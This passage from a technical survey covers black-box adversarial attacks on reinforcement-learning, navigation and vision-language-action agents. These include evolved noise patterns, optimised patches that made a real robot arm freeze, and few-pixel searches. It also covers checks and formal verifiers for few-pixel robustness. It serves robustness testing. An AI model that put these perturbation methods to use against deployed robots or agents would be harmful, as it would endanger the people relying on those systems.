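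*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; a different Fan from the driving study) describes an attack that makes no policy queries. It uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, and some practice in a matching simulator, to train three models: a substitute agent, a model of the robot's movements and a score for unsafe situations. It then calculates perturbations from their gradients. The attack caused more safety violations than every other method with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions. The controllers read small sets of sensor values, so it is unclear whether 20 episodes would be enough for an agent that sees through a camera.

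### What SimBA and Square were set to minimise

Both methods come from image classification, where they lower the score of the correct class. A robot's action is a list of continuous commands without class scores, so a tester has to choose another quantity to optimise, such as how far the action moves from the original one. The SEBA paper doesn't state which quantity was used for SimBA and Square, and refers readers to a supplement for baseline details.

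This makes the result for Reacher Hard, in which a robot arm has to reach a small target, hard to interpret. Square left the return at 870.7, against 870.9 without an attack. SimBA cut it to 2.7 under the same pixel limit, so harmful perturbations existed. Square had only half as many queries, which could explain a weaker attack but is unlikely to explain one with almost no effect. An unsuitable objective is a plausible cause, so the result is poor evidence that Square fails on robots in general.

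The paper doesn't specify which version of SimBA it used, which also matters for finding sensitive pixels. With 400 queries, the version described earlier could alter at most 400 pixel values, each by about 3% of the brightness range. If such a small change ruined all five policies, it would be strong evidence that a small part of the image can control a robot. But another version adds wave patterns that cover the whole image.

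### Evolving a pattern over the camera

Li and Jiang (2026) took the second approach in *AdvNav*. They tested navigation agents that follow a written instruction, such as a route through a house, by moving between fixed viewpoints. At each viewpoint, the agent either picks a neighbouring one from a short list or stops. They applied the same perturbation to every image in an episode, so the search ran once per instruction instead of once per image.

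The pattern is Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that computer artists use to draw clouds. Over a camera image it looks like haze or dust on the lens. A few parameters determine the whole texture, so the search doesn't have to set each pixel separately. One round works as follows:

1. Generate ten noise patterns from the current population of parameters.
2. Add each pattern to the perturbation built up so far, or subtract it, depending on the current direction of the search.
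3. Let the agent follow the whole instruction under each of the ten results.
4. Keep the result that improves the attack most. If none improves it, keep the old perturbation and switch between adding and subtracting.
5. Take the two best patterns as parents, then recombine and randomly change their parameters to produce the next population.

The search runs for at most 20 rounds, or 200 episodes per instruction.

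### Feedback from routes and actions

Whether the agent reached its goal is a yes-or-no result and gives the search little to build on. Li and Jiang therefore use two more detailed scores. The trajectory score is

G = 0.5 × (increase in distance from the goal) − 0.5 × (change in path efficiency)

with both parts rescaled to a similar size. Path efficiency is zero if the agent fails, and otherwise falls as its route gets longer than necessary. G stays the same as long as the agent follows the same route.

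The action score covers those cases. It adds up, over every step t of the route,

R = Σₜ (probability of the likeliest wrong action − probability of the correct action)

Each term matches the score gap D from the earlier sections, except that it uses the correct action on a reference route instead of the agent's own preferred action. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, giving the correct actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90 and the most likely wrong actions 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, so R is −1.65. A perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.40 for the first decision and 0.55 and 0.40 for the second. The agent takes the same route, so G doesn't change, but R rises to −1.10 and the search keeps the perturbation.

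The search scores a candidate by the improvement in G if it makes the agent leave the reference route, and by R otherwise. Candidates that improve G always rank above those that only improve R.

The same idea could help search for a pixel that stays altered throughout an episode. A tester could rank candidates by the sum of D along the agent's normal route instead of comparing noisy returns. For a deterministic agent, this needs one query per stored observation for each candidate and no new environment steps, but the sum doesn't capture what happens once the agent leaves that route.

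### How much each part contributes

Li and Jiang tested HAMT, a Transformer-based navigation agent, with parts of the attack method switched off. An attack counts as successful if the agent completes the instruction without the perturbation but fails with it.

| Building up the perturbation | Evolving the patterns | Feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 23.4% |
| Yes | Yes | Trajectory score | 30.9% |
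| Yes | Yes | Action score | 45.7% |
| No | Yes | Both | 26.6% |
| Yes | No | Both | 38.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Both | 47.9% |

The first row is a plain random search, so the rise from 23.4% to 30.9% can't be credited to the trajectory score alone. The percentages all fit a sample of 94 instructions, in which case using both scores rather than the action score alone adds only two instructions (45 against 43). The action score therefore provides nearly all the guidance, but it requires the agent's action probabilities. A tester who can't read them is limited to the method in the second row, which beats random search by only seven instructions.

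Most of the benefit came from adding one useful pattern to another, and evolution contributed less than readers might expect from the method's description. When it used both scores but did not build up the perturbation, evolution succeeded on three more instructions than random search.

A separate test varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round. Success rose to 47.2% with 20 rounds of 10 candidates and was the same with 25 rounds of 12. It was only 42.7% with 20 rounds of 12, although a larger population should not make the search worse. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 89 instructions, in which case the difference would be only four instructions. Success appears to level off at about 200 candidates in total, but the test did not go beyond 300.

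It is less clear that AdvNav's search is better than the alternatives. Li and Jiang also optimised the same kind of noise with NES, which estimates the gradient from random directions, and the attack succeeded on 39.3% of instructions. They compare this with 47.9% for AdvNav, but 39.3% fits the sample of 89 instructions and 47.9% fits the sample of 94. On the sample of 89, AdvNav succeeded on 47.2%, or seven more instructions than NES, a difference that could be due to chance. SimBA and Bayesian optimisation did much worse, with about 20% each.

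### Results on two kinds of navigation agent

The main test of HAMT used 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings. AdvNav succeeded on 49.7%, and the agent's average distance from the goal when it stopped rose from 3.9 to 6.1 metres. A black patch positioned by Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 38.7%, Gaussian noise on 19.1% and a change in brightness on 7.7%. The 100% success rate in one building is weak evidence, because the figures for that building are consistent with a sample of only six instructions.

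Li and Jiang report an average of 6.8 rounds per attack, at about 32 seconds per round. This average probably covers only successful attacks. Half the searches failed, and if those ran for the full 20 rounds, the average over all searches would be above 10. Including the failures gives an average of about 13 rounds, or 134 episodes and seven minutes per instruction.

The second agent, MapGPT, uses a general vision-language model to choose where to go next. On 165 instructions, AdvNav's success rate was 66.0% with Qwen3-VL as the model and 87.3% with GPT-4V. The rates were 58.8% and 76.9% for Gaussian noise, and 17.8% and 27.4% for the black patch. This reverses the ranking of patches and noise found for HAMT, so a tester should not rely on a single kind of pattern.

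The MapGPT figures may be too high, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. An agent that failed by chance in 1% of its runs would fail at least once in 200 runs 87% of the time, even if the pattern did nothing. With GPT-4V, AdvNav's percentage fits a starting group of 63 successful instructions and the black patch's fits one of 73, so either the agent's results without an attack changed between runs or the methods used different instructions. The main text reports no repeated runs on clean images and doesn't explain how the search obtained action probabilities from MapGPT.

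### Small patches as a compromise

Neither SEBA nor AdvNav can identify a sensitive pixel, because SEBA's generator may alter every pixel value in the image and AdvNav's texture covers the whole view. SEBA's largest changes do not reliably show which pixels are sensitive either, since a large change may have little effect on the action. A tester can still use either method to find the frame where the agent first goes wrong, then run a pixel search on that frame.

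The black patch in the AdvNav tests keeps more information about location. Its shape and colour are fixed, so a search only has to choose its position, and the result shows which part of the view the agent needed. The patch is much coarser than a pixel, though, and one that hides a doorway reveals little about quirks in the network.

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) used differential evolution to test patches of only a few pixels on four models that match images to written descriptions (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT) and on two ordinary classifiers. Many robots that follow instructions use similar networks to process their camera images, although the tested models are not themselves agents.

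They compared scattered pixels with rows, columns, diagonals and square patches. For a connected shape, each candidate lists only one position and the colour of each pixel, so 16 pixels take 50 numbers instead of the 80 needed for scattered pixels. They used D as the fitness. Each search ran 300 candidates for 100 generations, or about 30,000 queries. The search started every mutant from the best candidate and, unlike standard differential evolution, kept the best 300 from the old and new candidates combined.

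On ALIGN, differential evolution changed the labels of 99 out of 100 images with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, less than 0.02% of the image. Random search with the same number of candidates changed 85. This comparison is a fairer test of differential evolution than the one in the original one-pixel study, and it shows a moderate advantage on a model where harmful patches were easy to find.

Scattered pixels worked better on most of the other models. When the search had to produce a particular wrong label on CLIP, 16 scattered pixels succeeded on 68% of images and a 16-pixel patch on 50%. Botocan and colleagues suggest that scattered pixels did better because CLIP's network divides the image into squares, and they disturb more of those squares than a patch does. ALIGN uses small convolutional filters, which a compact patch can fill. But the two ordinary classifiers also use convolutional filters,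 and scattered pixels worked best on both. A tester therefore can't predict the best shape from the type of network and should try at least scattered pixels and a patch.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Several recent studies describe black-box image attacks on these models, but some do not use the target's responses to search for a better perturbation. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds preset kinds of noise to the images in its black-box test. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) calculates a patch from one model's gradients and then tries it on others.

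In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched for a patch using only the movements the model predicted. Their method, DURA, makes a natural-looking patch with a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by removing noise in small steps. At each step, DURA makes random changes to the picture's compressed form, measures how close each version brings the robot to a chosen action, and combines the results into an estimated gradient. It optimises one patch over many camera images, so the search doesn't have to start again for each new image.

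Han and colleagues also included an ordinary patch that nobody had optimised. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that failed.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Optimised pixel by pixel with NES | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA | 86.0% | 100% |

On OpenVLA, an ordinary picture alone caused 16 more failures per 100 tasks. Estimating gradients for the patch's pixels added only about three more, despite using the same query budget as DURA. On OpenVLA's long tasks, DURA raised the failure rate to 80%, but the ordinary picture had already raised it to 67%.

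DURA used 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 per patch. The number of policy queries may be much higher, because the method tests each version of the patch on a batch of images. With the batches of 16 that Han and colleagues used in their timing tests, it would be about 3.3 million. In one test, cutting the budget from 2,048 to 128 queries per update lowered the failure rate from 100% to 49%.

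They also printed patches and placed them in front of a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm froze when a patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused it to freeze, but the paper gives no success rate for the real robot.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres in the robot's workspace. (This is not the Yang who studied timing rules.) The pattern had 128 by 128 colour pixels, or 49,152 numbers, which they optimised with SPSA. This method changes every number up or down at random, then reverses all the changes, and compares the two results. Each step takes two episodes, however many numbers there are, but gives only a very rough estimate of the gradient. By the formula in the previous section, the estimate's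 cosine with the true gradient is about 0.005. The search ran for 500 steps per combination of model and task and took about a week on one graphics processor.

With the ball in view, the success rate of the model Pi0 fell from 75% to 36% on simple simulated scenes and from 35% to 2% on cluttered ones. On a real robot, it fell from 60% to 28% over five tasks. Yang and colleagues don't report a test with a plain ball, and the results for ordinary patches show that a new object can cause failures by itself. However, they also optimised patterns with only one part of their objective, and the weakest of these lowered success rates by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with 31 to 40 for the full method. The pattern therefore seems to matter.

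Anyone reusing the method should check the signs in the objective. As printed, the search minimises two terms that get smaller when the robot stays on course and completes its task, which is the opposite of what the attack needs.

None of these tests on vision-language-action models limits the number of altered pixels, and none uses differential evolution. The connected shapes that Botocan and colleagues used would be a simple place to start. A small square of a single colour needs five numbers (its position and three colour values), the same as one colour pixel. Once the search finds a sensitive position, a tester can shrink the square.

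## Checking that a pixel the search found is a real weakness

A search produces a pixel and a measure of its effect, such as a score gap of 0.03 or a return that fell by half. That measurement may be largely due to chance, and even if it is accurate, changing the pixel may not affect anything important in the game.

As a first check, the tester should group actions that do the same thing before counting successes, which takes no queries. Atari agents often have several such actions. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song tried out the six actions of a Pong agent and found only three effects: the bat moves up, moves down or stays still. A pixel that switches the agent from one "up" action to the other gives a positive D but has no effect on play.

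The other checks each support a different conclusion.

| Check | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| New episodes | The agent really loses return, and by about this much |
| Random pixels in the same frames | The position of the pixel matters, as well as the timing |
| Neighbouring pixels | The weakness covers a small area |
| New searches on the same frame | The frame has several weak spots, if the searches end in different places |
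| Other frames | The weakness lasts beyond one moment |
| Separately trained agents | The weakness comes from the task or the training method, not from one training run |
| Changes to the game itself | The agent relies on this part of the picture in normal play |
| Resizing, compression, lighting and movement | The change could reach the agent through a camera |

### Measuring the winner again

The best result among many noisy measurements usually overstates the true effect. In an invented example, an agent's return averages 200 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 100. A tester tries 400 pixels, none of which has any effect, and runs ten episodes with each. Each pixel's average return then has a standard error of about 32 points. The lowest of the 400 averages is typically about three standard errors below the true average, or about 106 points, so the tester seems to have found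 a pixel that cuts the return by 47%.

Real effects can be missed in the same way. If one of the 400 pixels really lowered the agent's score by 40 points, it would have the lowest average only about 5% of the time.

Differential evolution offers no protection, because its selection rule keeps the luckiest score unless the tester measures the survivors again.

A tester can avoid this bias by playing new episodes with the winning pixel, on seeds the search never used, and reporting only the new average. With 200 episodes the standard error falls to 7 points, and a harmless pixel would average between 186 and 214 about 95% of the time. Remeasuring the ten best pixels and reporting the lowest result brings back some of the bias, about 11 points in this example. It is better to choose among the ten on one set of episodes and measure the chosen pixel on another.

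If the pixel is changed in only one frame, that frame will probably never recur in a new episode, so the tester can return to the saved state, show the agent the altered image once, and let play continue with different seeds. A deterministic agent will respond to the altered image with the same action every time, so its action only needs to be measured once. The resulting loss of return can vary between seeds, so it needs to be measured over several runs.

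### Random pixels in the same frames

The simplest control is to give random pixels in the same frames the brightness that the search chose. If none of 100 random pixels changes the agent's action, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of pixels would, so the location matters. If 30 of them do, the agent was probably close to changing its action anyway. Qu and colleagues report no comparison with random pixels, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the choice of pixels.

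The control has to use the same frames because timing alone can make a large difference. Comparing a well-timed pixel with badly timed noise would mostly measure the effect of timing. In Pong, Kos and Song found that perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, was not particularly effective, while making about 120 perturbations when the agent expected a high reward was very effective.

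### Random noise as a baseline

Noise spread over the whole image is another possible control. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier work on game-playing agents should have used such noise as the baseline.

They assumed an attacker who can watch the agent play but can't query it. From 500 recorded episodes, they trained a network to predict the agent's next action, or its next ten, from recent observations and actions. The predictions were right 82% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. They then used this network's gradients to calculate perturbations with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which takes several smaller steps, and applied them to the real agent's current input. They tested the attack on three types of agent playing Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with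 four numerical inputs, and on DQN agents playing Pong and Space Invaders.

Over 20 runs per condition, neither method reduced the score significantly more than Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On Cartpole, the calculated perturbations changed the agent's action more often than noise did, but reduced the return by about the same amount, so counting changed actions can't replace measuring the return. The results varied widely with when the attack began, so 20 runs might be too few to detect a moderate advantage over noise.

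Zhao and colleagues go further, saying that the attacks in earlier research also beat noise only marginally. Kos and Song had already found otherwise for attacks that use the agent's own weights. Their Pong agent coped with random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and did badly only at 0.05 or more. Perturbations calculated from its gradients worked at 0.001 to 0.005. The similar results that Zhao and colleagues got from attacks and noise are therefore better evidence about transferred perturbations than about agents in general. One likely reason, which they suggest, is that a successful attack takes the agent into situations the predicting network never saw, which makes the predictions worse.

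"Equal size" is also hard to define for a few-pixel perturbation. Turning one pixel from black to white in a single frame has an L2 norm of 1. Noise with the same norm changes each of the 7,056 pixels by about 0.012, or three of the 256 grey levels. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a norm of 0.8 made the Pong agent fail, while the Space Invaders agent failed only at a norm of at least 4.0. Noise of about the same strength hardly affected Kos and Song's agent, which had a different training algorithm and a smaller image. A tester therefore can't reuse another agent's noise baseline. For a few-pixel search, the fairer control is the same number of random pixels with the same brightness. Full-image noise is also useful because it shows how fragile the agent is in general.

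Zhao and colleagues do claim one advantage over noise. In what they call a time-bomb attack, a single perturbed image changes the agent's action several steps later. On Pong, an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, took a different action one to nine steps later in 50% to 76% of cases. However, the results table in the shorter version of their paper has no figures for noise. Once an agent has made one different move, it sees different images and will often act differently later, whatever caused the first change. Without figures for noise to compare against, these rates don't show that the attacker can choose when the agent fails.

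### Neighbouring pixels

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su tested how much the exact position matters. They ran the differential evolution attack against LeNet and ResNet classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. After each successful attack, they moved the colour change once to a random pixel and once to one of the eight neighbouring pixels.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 59% | 33% |
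| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel was seven to ten times as likely to work as moving it to a random position. This is more direct evidence of the local structure that differential evolution needs, at least on classifiers. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts are receptive fields, the small patches of the image that each unit in a convolutional layer responds to. The same may apply to game-playing agents with such layers. But two thirds of moves to a neighbour failed, so the exact position still matters.

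When testing an agent, the tester can try all eight neighbouring pixels, as described earlier, and should also vary the pixel's brightness. Kos and Song plotted a Pong agent's action as they changed one image in two directions, and found that small changes switched the action repeatedly. Some of this switching may be noise, because the agent chose its actions at random and they recorded the most common action from only seven samples. If a pixel works at one brightness but fails at the levels on either side, even slight sensor noise could undo the effect.

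Vargas and Su also tried to see how one pixel can have such a large effect. Their propagation maps compare the outputs inside the network with and without the altered pixel. For layer i, the map at position (x, y) is

PMᵢ(x, y) = maxₖ |Fᵢₖ(x, y) − F′ᵢₖ(x, y)|

where Fᵢₖ is the output of the layer's k-th filter on the original image and F′ᵢₖ its output on the altered one. (The printed formula omits the absolute value, which would hide the places where the pixel made an output stronger.) In a successful attack on ResNet, the difference began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer.

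A large spread does not prove that a pixel is harmful, though. In one failed attack, the change spread just as strongly, but the network's confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 318 successful attacks and 682 failed ones, the average size of the difference did not distinguish the two groups. Drawing the maps also requires access to the inside of the network. The maps help explain why a single pixel can matter, but a tester still needs to check the network's output to see whether a particular pixel does.

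### New searches, other frames and other agents

Searches from new random populations may end in different places. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, found that classifiers often have several weak spots per image. They separated the main object from the background in 500 CIFAR-10 images and ran differential evolution on the whole image and on each part separately.

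| Network | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Network in Network | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

For VGG-16, searching only the object succeeded on 41.6% of the images and searching only the background succeeded on 18.2%, a total of 59.8%. Searching the whole image succeeded on 43.4%. Unless the whole-image search missed many vulnerable images, at least 16.4% of the images had a sensitive pixel in both the object and the background. The object was about twice as vulnerable as the background, but these rates don't account for how much of each image the object covers.

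Making an agent robust to one pixel may leave it sensitive to others. The tester can look for these by repeating the search and excluding the area around each pixel already found.

The tester should also try the pixel on other stored frames. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the pixel from one attacked frame sometimes worked on the next without further search. Kos and Song similarly found that, for changes to the whole image, calculating a new perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it in between did as much damage as calculating one for every frame. A pixel that works on many frames is worth testing as a permanent fault, such as a stuck camera pixel.

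Testing the pixel on a second agent, trained from a different random seed, shows whether the weakness is specific to one training run. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes work in which agents trained by different algorithms, and on different games, shared directions of high sensitivity. Agents trained to resist perturbations had similar directions. That work did not concern single pixels, so whether sensitive pixels also carry over between agents is an open question.

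### Whether the agent normally relies on the pixel

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small area around each position and measuring how far the action scores moved:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(s) − u(sᵢⱼ)‖²

Here u(s) is the list of raw action scores for the original image, and u(sᵢⱼ) is the list after blurring around (i, j). They used an 80 by 80 image and calculated a value at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a map takes about 256 queries. A black-box tester who can read raw scores can make such a map.

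The map shows where removing information by blurring affects the agent, whereas the pixel search tests the effect of adding a white pixel. Blurring an empty part of the Pong screen has no effect, but a white dot there might look like a ball. The search can therefore find a sensitive pixel in an area the map leaves blank without contradicting the map. Such a pixel suggests that the agent reacts to something unusual there, not that it normally uses that part of the screen.

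An agent sometimes relies on a single small detail. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded the move an expert agent would make. Agents trained with these hints scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell them from ordinary agents by watching them play. Saliency maps made the difference clear. Among 31 students who compared a hint-trained Breakout agent with an ordinary one, the share who picked the ordinary agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

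Saliency maps can also mislead. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps and found that only three had further experimental support. They then tested three such explanations by changing the game, using a version of Atari that lets researchers move objects and edit the score.

- In Breakout, the map highlighted the gap in the bricks, as if the agent were aiming at it. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlight did not reliably follow the gap.
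- In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player seemed to stand out more. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to the map.
- Also in Amidar, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player. Changing the displayed number lowered the agent's rewards, but the maps looked nearly the same as before.

The last result matters most for a pixel search. The agent's play depended on a number that should make no difference to a good player, and the map did not show when that dependence was harmful. A sensitive pixel among the score digits could indicate the same problem. To confirm it, the tester would have to change the score and watch what the agent does.

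The choice of saliency map matters too. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They point out that a DQN's outputs reflect both how good the situation is and how good each action is. A region can therefore affect every score without affecting the choice between actions. The score gap D avoids this problem when the tester calculates it from raw scores, because a change that raises every score equally cancels out.

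A check that takes less work is to look at the pixel in recorded play. If it has been black in every one of 10,000 recorded frames, its brightness can't have guided any of the agent's decisions in them. Turning it white therefore tests the agent on an image outside its normal experience. A failure there is still a weakness, but a different one from relying on the wrong detail.

### A false ball or a quirk

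Some sensitive pixels lie on objects that matter to the task. In a shooting game, Wang found that perturbations fell on the player's gun and the aliens, and took this as a sign that the agent had learned which objects matter. Those perturbations were computed from gradients and could alter the whole image, but a search limited to a few pixels may well find the same objects.

To test whether a pixel imitates a ball, the tester can place the real ball at the pixel's position in the simulator. If the agent makes the same move, it is probably detecting the pixel as a ball. The effect should also persist when the tester moves the pixel slightly or gives it the ball's usual brightness. If the pixel works only at one position and one unusual brightness, and the real ball produces a different response, the effect is more likely a quirk of the network.

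Mistaking the changed pixel for the ball is sometimes reasonable, since a human player might also hesitate if the picture showed two balls with nothing to distinguish them. But when the search changes the same pixel in all four stacked frames, the false ball stays still while the real one moves, so an agent that uses motion properly should be able to ignore it.

### Whether a camera could produce the change

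Qu and colleagues altered the image after the software had shrunk it. Each processed pixel blends about 4.8 screen pixels, so if the software shrinks the image by plain averaging, one white pixel on a black screen raises a processed pixel by at most 21% of the brightness range. Making a processed pixel fully white would take a small white patch on the screen. JPEG compression weakens the change further because it mainly removes fine detail, such as an isolated bright pixel.

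For a camera, the source of the pixel change δ determines whether it is added before or after T, a change in lighting or camera position. A mark on an object goes through T with the rest of the scene s, giving T(s + δ), while a stuck pixel on the sensor stays where it is, giving T(s) + δ. Resizing and compression come last in both cases. The tester can draw many random versions of T, compare the agent's action with and without the pixel change under each one, and measure the share of versions in which the action differs. This takes two queries per version.

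The comparison without the pixel is essential because ordinary image changes alone can make an agent fail. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), rotating the image by 3 degrees cut a Pong agent's average score to −20.6, close to the minimum of −21. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that small changes in perspective, blur, rotation, brightness, contrast and compression do more damage than adversarial perturbations, and that agents with certified adversarial training are even more vulnerable to these changes. If an agent fails whenever its camera tilts slightly, fixing that is more urgent than fixing its sensitivity to one pixel.

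Qu and colleagues suggest that a sticker or faded paint on a stop sign could act as a few-pixel change. But a sticker covers more pixels as a car approaches, so one that works at 30 metres may not work at 10. The tester would have to check the sticker throughout the approach.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that people and other agents can usually change what an agent observes only by acting in the same world. The researchers trained opponents in simulated robot contests for less than 3% as many steps as the victims. The opponents won reliably by moving in ways that confused the victims rather than by playing well. The victims observed body positions rather than images, but the same limit applies to a game on a screen. If no legal game position produces the altered image, an opponent can't create it by playing, so the pixel is a threat only where someone can interfere with the image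 itself.

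## Judging an agent when the search finds nothing

A search that finds no sensitive pixel may have missed one. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, differential evolution failed on at least 59 images on which simulated annealing succeeded under the same limits on pixels and queries. A tester should therefore look for faults in the search before treating its failure as evidence that the agent is robust.

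### Causes of a failed search

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The budget is too small | Repeat with two, four and eight times the queries, and see whether more frames break |
| The action scores are flat or saturated | Count the different fitness values among the first few hundred random candidates |
| The objective is wrong | Find the costliest action from a saved state, then search for that action directly |
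| The encoding can't express the weakness | Encode a perturbation that works, decode it, and compare the two images |
| The agent responds at random | Submit the unaltered image 100 times, and compare the spread of its scores with the spread across candidates |
| Preprocessing removes the change | Count how many candidates change the scores at all |

Even if success stops rising as the budget grows, a different search might break more frames. Running two different searches on the same frames gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable frames both have missed. Suppose each search breaks 30 of 100 frames, with 15 frames in common. The second search broke half of the frames that the first one did, so it probably breaks about half of all the vulnerable frames, which puts the total near 60. Together the searches have found 45, leaving about 15. The number missed is probably higher than this,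 because both searches tend to succeed on the easiest frames.

Flat scores can come from softmax, as described earlier, or from software that rounds probabilities to two decimal places. Raw scores solve both problems if the tester can get them. Otherwise, the tester can alter larger patches until the scores change, then shrink them.

Randomness in the agent's scores misleads a search in the same way as noisy returns, and the remedy is again to average repeated queries.

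A wrong objective can make a search fail completely, as may have happened to Square on the Reacher Hard task. An unsuitable encoding can do the same. For example, if the encoding gives a pixel the same brightness in all four stacked frames, the search can't find a pixel that has to flicker.

### Planting a weakness

The tester can check the whole search by deliberately giving the agent a weakness. A short wrapper around the agent returns a different action whenever a chosen dark area of the image contains a pixel brighter than 127. The tester then runs the search as usual.

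With an area of 21 by 21 pixels, about 3% of random one-pixel candidates work, and the chance that 400 random draws all miss is about three in a million. A search that misses an area this large probably has a programming error, such as swapped rows and columns. The tester can then shrink the area. A random search with 400 queries should find a 9 by 9 area in nine runs out of ten and a 5 by 5 area in about half. Repeated runs at each size show the smallest weakness the search finds reliably, which is useful to report alongside a negative result.

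A sudden trigger gives differential evolution no gradual change in score to follow. In a second version, the code lowers the preferred action's score gradually as a bright pixel gets closer to the area. Differential evolution should now beat random search, and if it doesn't, its settings or encoding need attention. Neither version tests how the agent's own network behaves near a weakness. For that, the tester could use an agent trained with hint pixels, like those of Greydanus and colleagues, because its weakness lies inside the network.

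If the owner can share the weights, a gradient attack under the same pixel limit is another check. If it succeeds on a frame where the black-box search failed, the search missed a pixel change that works. If it fails too, the evidence for robustness is stronger but is not proof. An attack designed for few-pixel changes is a better choice here, since ordinary gradient methods can do less damage than Sparse-RS.

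### Proving that no pixel works

The simplest way to prove that no single pixel can change the agent's action is to try every one. At 0.4 milliseconds per query, testing all 1.8 million combinations of position and grey level takes 12 minutes. The proof requires a deterministic agent and covers only pixels that have the same brightness in all four stacked frames. Scanning every pair of pixels would take about 20 years.

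Verifiers check many settings at once, but they need the network's weights. Calzone, a verifier by Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (SPLASH 2023), relies on the fact that if no change to a large set of pixels can alter the label, no change to a few of them can either. For example, four pixels A, B, C and D form six pairs, and each pair is contained in at least one of the sets ABC, ABD and BCD. Proving those three sets safe proves all six pairs safe.

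The saving is much greater on a real image. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Since a set of 50 pixels contains 2.1 million sets of five, as few as 1.15 million larger sets might cover them all, although real coverings need more because the sets overlap. Calzone works as follows:

1. Test random pixel sets of different sizes, and use the success rates and times to choose a size.
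2. Cover the image with sets of that size.
3. For each set, let all its pixels take any brightness, and ask an existing verifier for small changes whether the label can change.
4. If the verifier can't prove a set safe, cover that set with smaller ones and repeat. A slower, exact solver settles any set that has shrunk to the permitted number of pixels.

Calzone verified robustness to changes in up to five pixels, usually within a few minutes and in the hardest cases within a few hours. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced its successor, CoVerD. CoVerD allows sets of different sizes in a covering and predicts those sizes before building it, so it can compare many coverings quickly. It completed some six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

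### Tighter bounds and faster proofs

In step 3, the verifier calculates a linear function of the pixels for each rival label that never exceeds the preferred label's lead over that rival. It then finds each function's lowest value. If that value is above zero for every rival, the label can't change.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, improved the last part of this calculation. For a greyscale image s with brightness from 0 to 1, the most that pixel i can lower a function with weights wᵢ is

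dᵢ = min(−wᵢsᵢ, wᵢ(1 − sᵢ))

The older method added up dᵢ for every pixel in the set, but when at most t pixels can change, only the t most negative values need to be added. Suppose the function equals 1.0 on the original image and three pixels can lower it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting all three gives −0.2, which doesn't show whether the label is safe. If only two pixels can change, the lowest value is 0.1, so the label is safe. Adding only the t most negative values made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

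Like a failed search, a failed proof leaves open whether an image has a sensitive pixel. Across eight networks, Calzone had proved that 692 of 726 correctly classified images had no sensitive pixel. The new bound, applied once to the whole image without dividing it into sets, proved this for only 230 of them.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Its verifier can fix one altered pixel and check it together with any four others. On a 28 by 28 image, one successful check rules out 15.5 billion sets of five. If the check fails, the verifier fixes a second pixel and tries again. For each image, it tests a sample of cases to decide whether this method or a covering will be quicker.

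The table counts network-image pairs with no known successful attack. Most proofs had a time limit of 30 minutes on a server with four powerful graphics processors.

| Pixels changed | Cases without a known attack | Proved by CoVerD with the 2025 bound | Proved by FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 950 | 952 |
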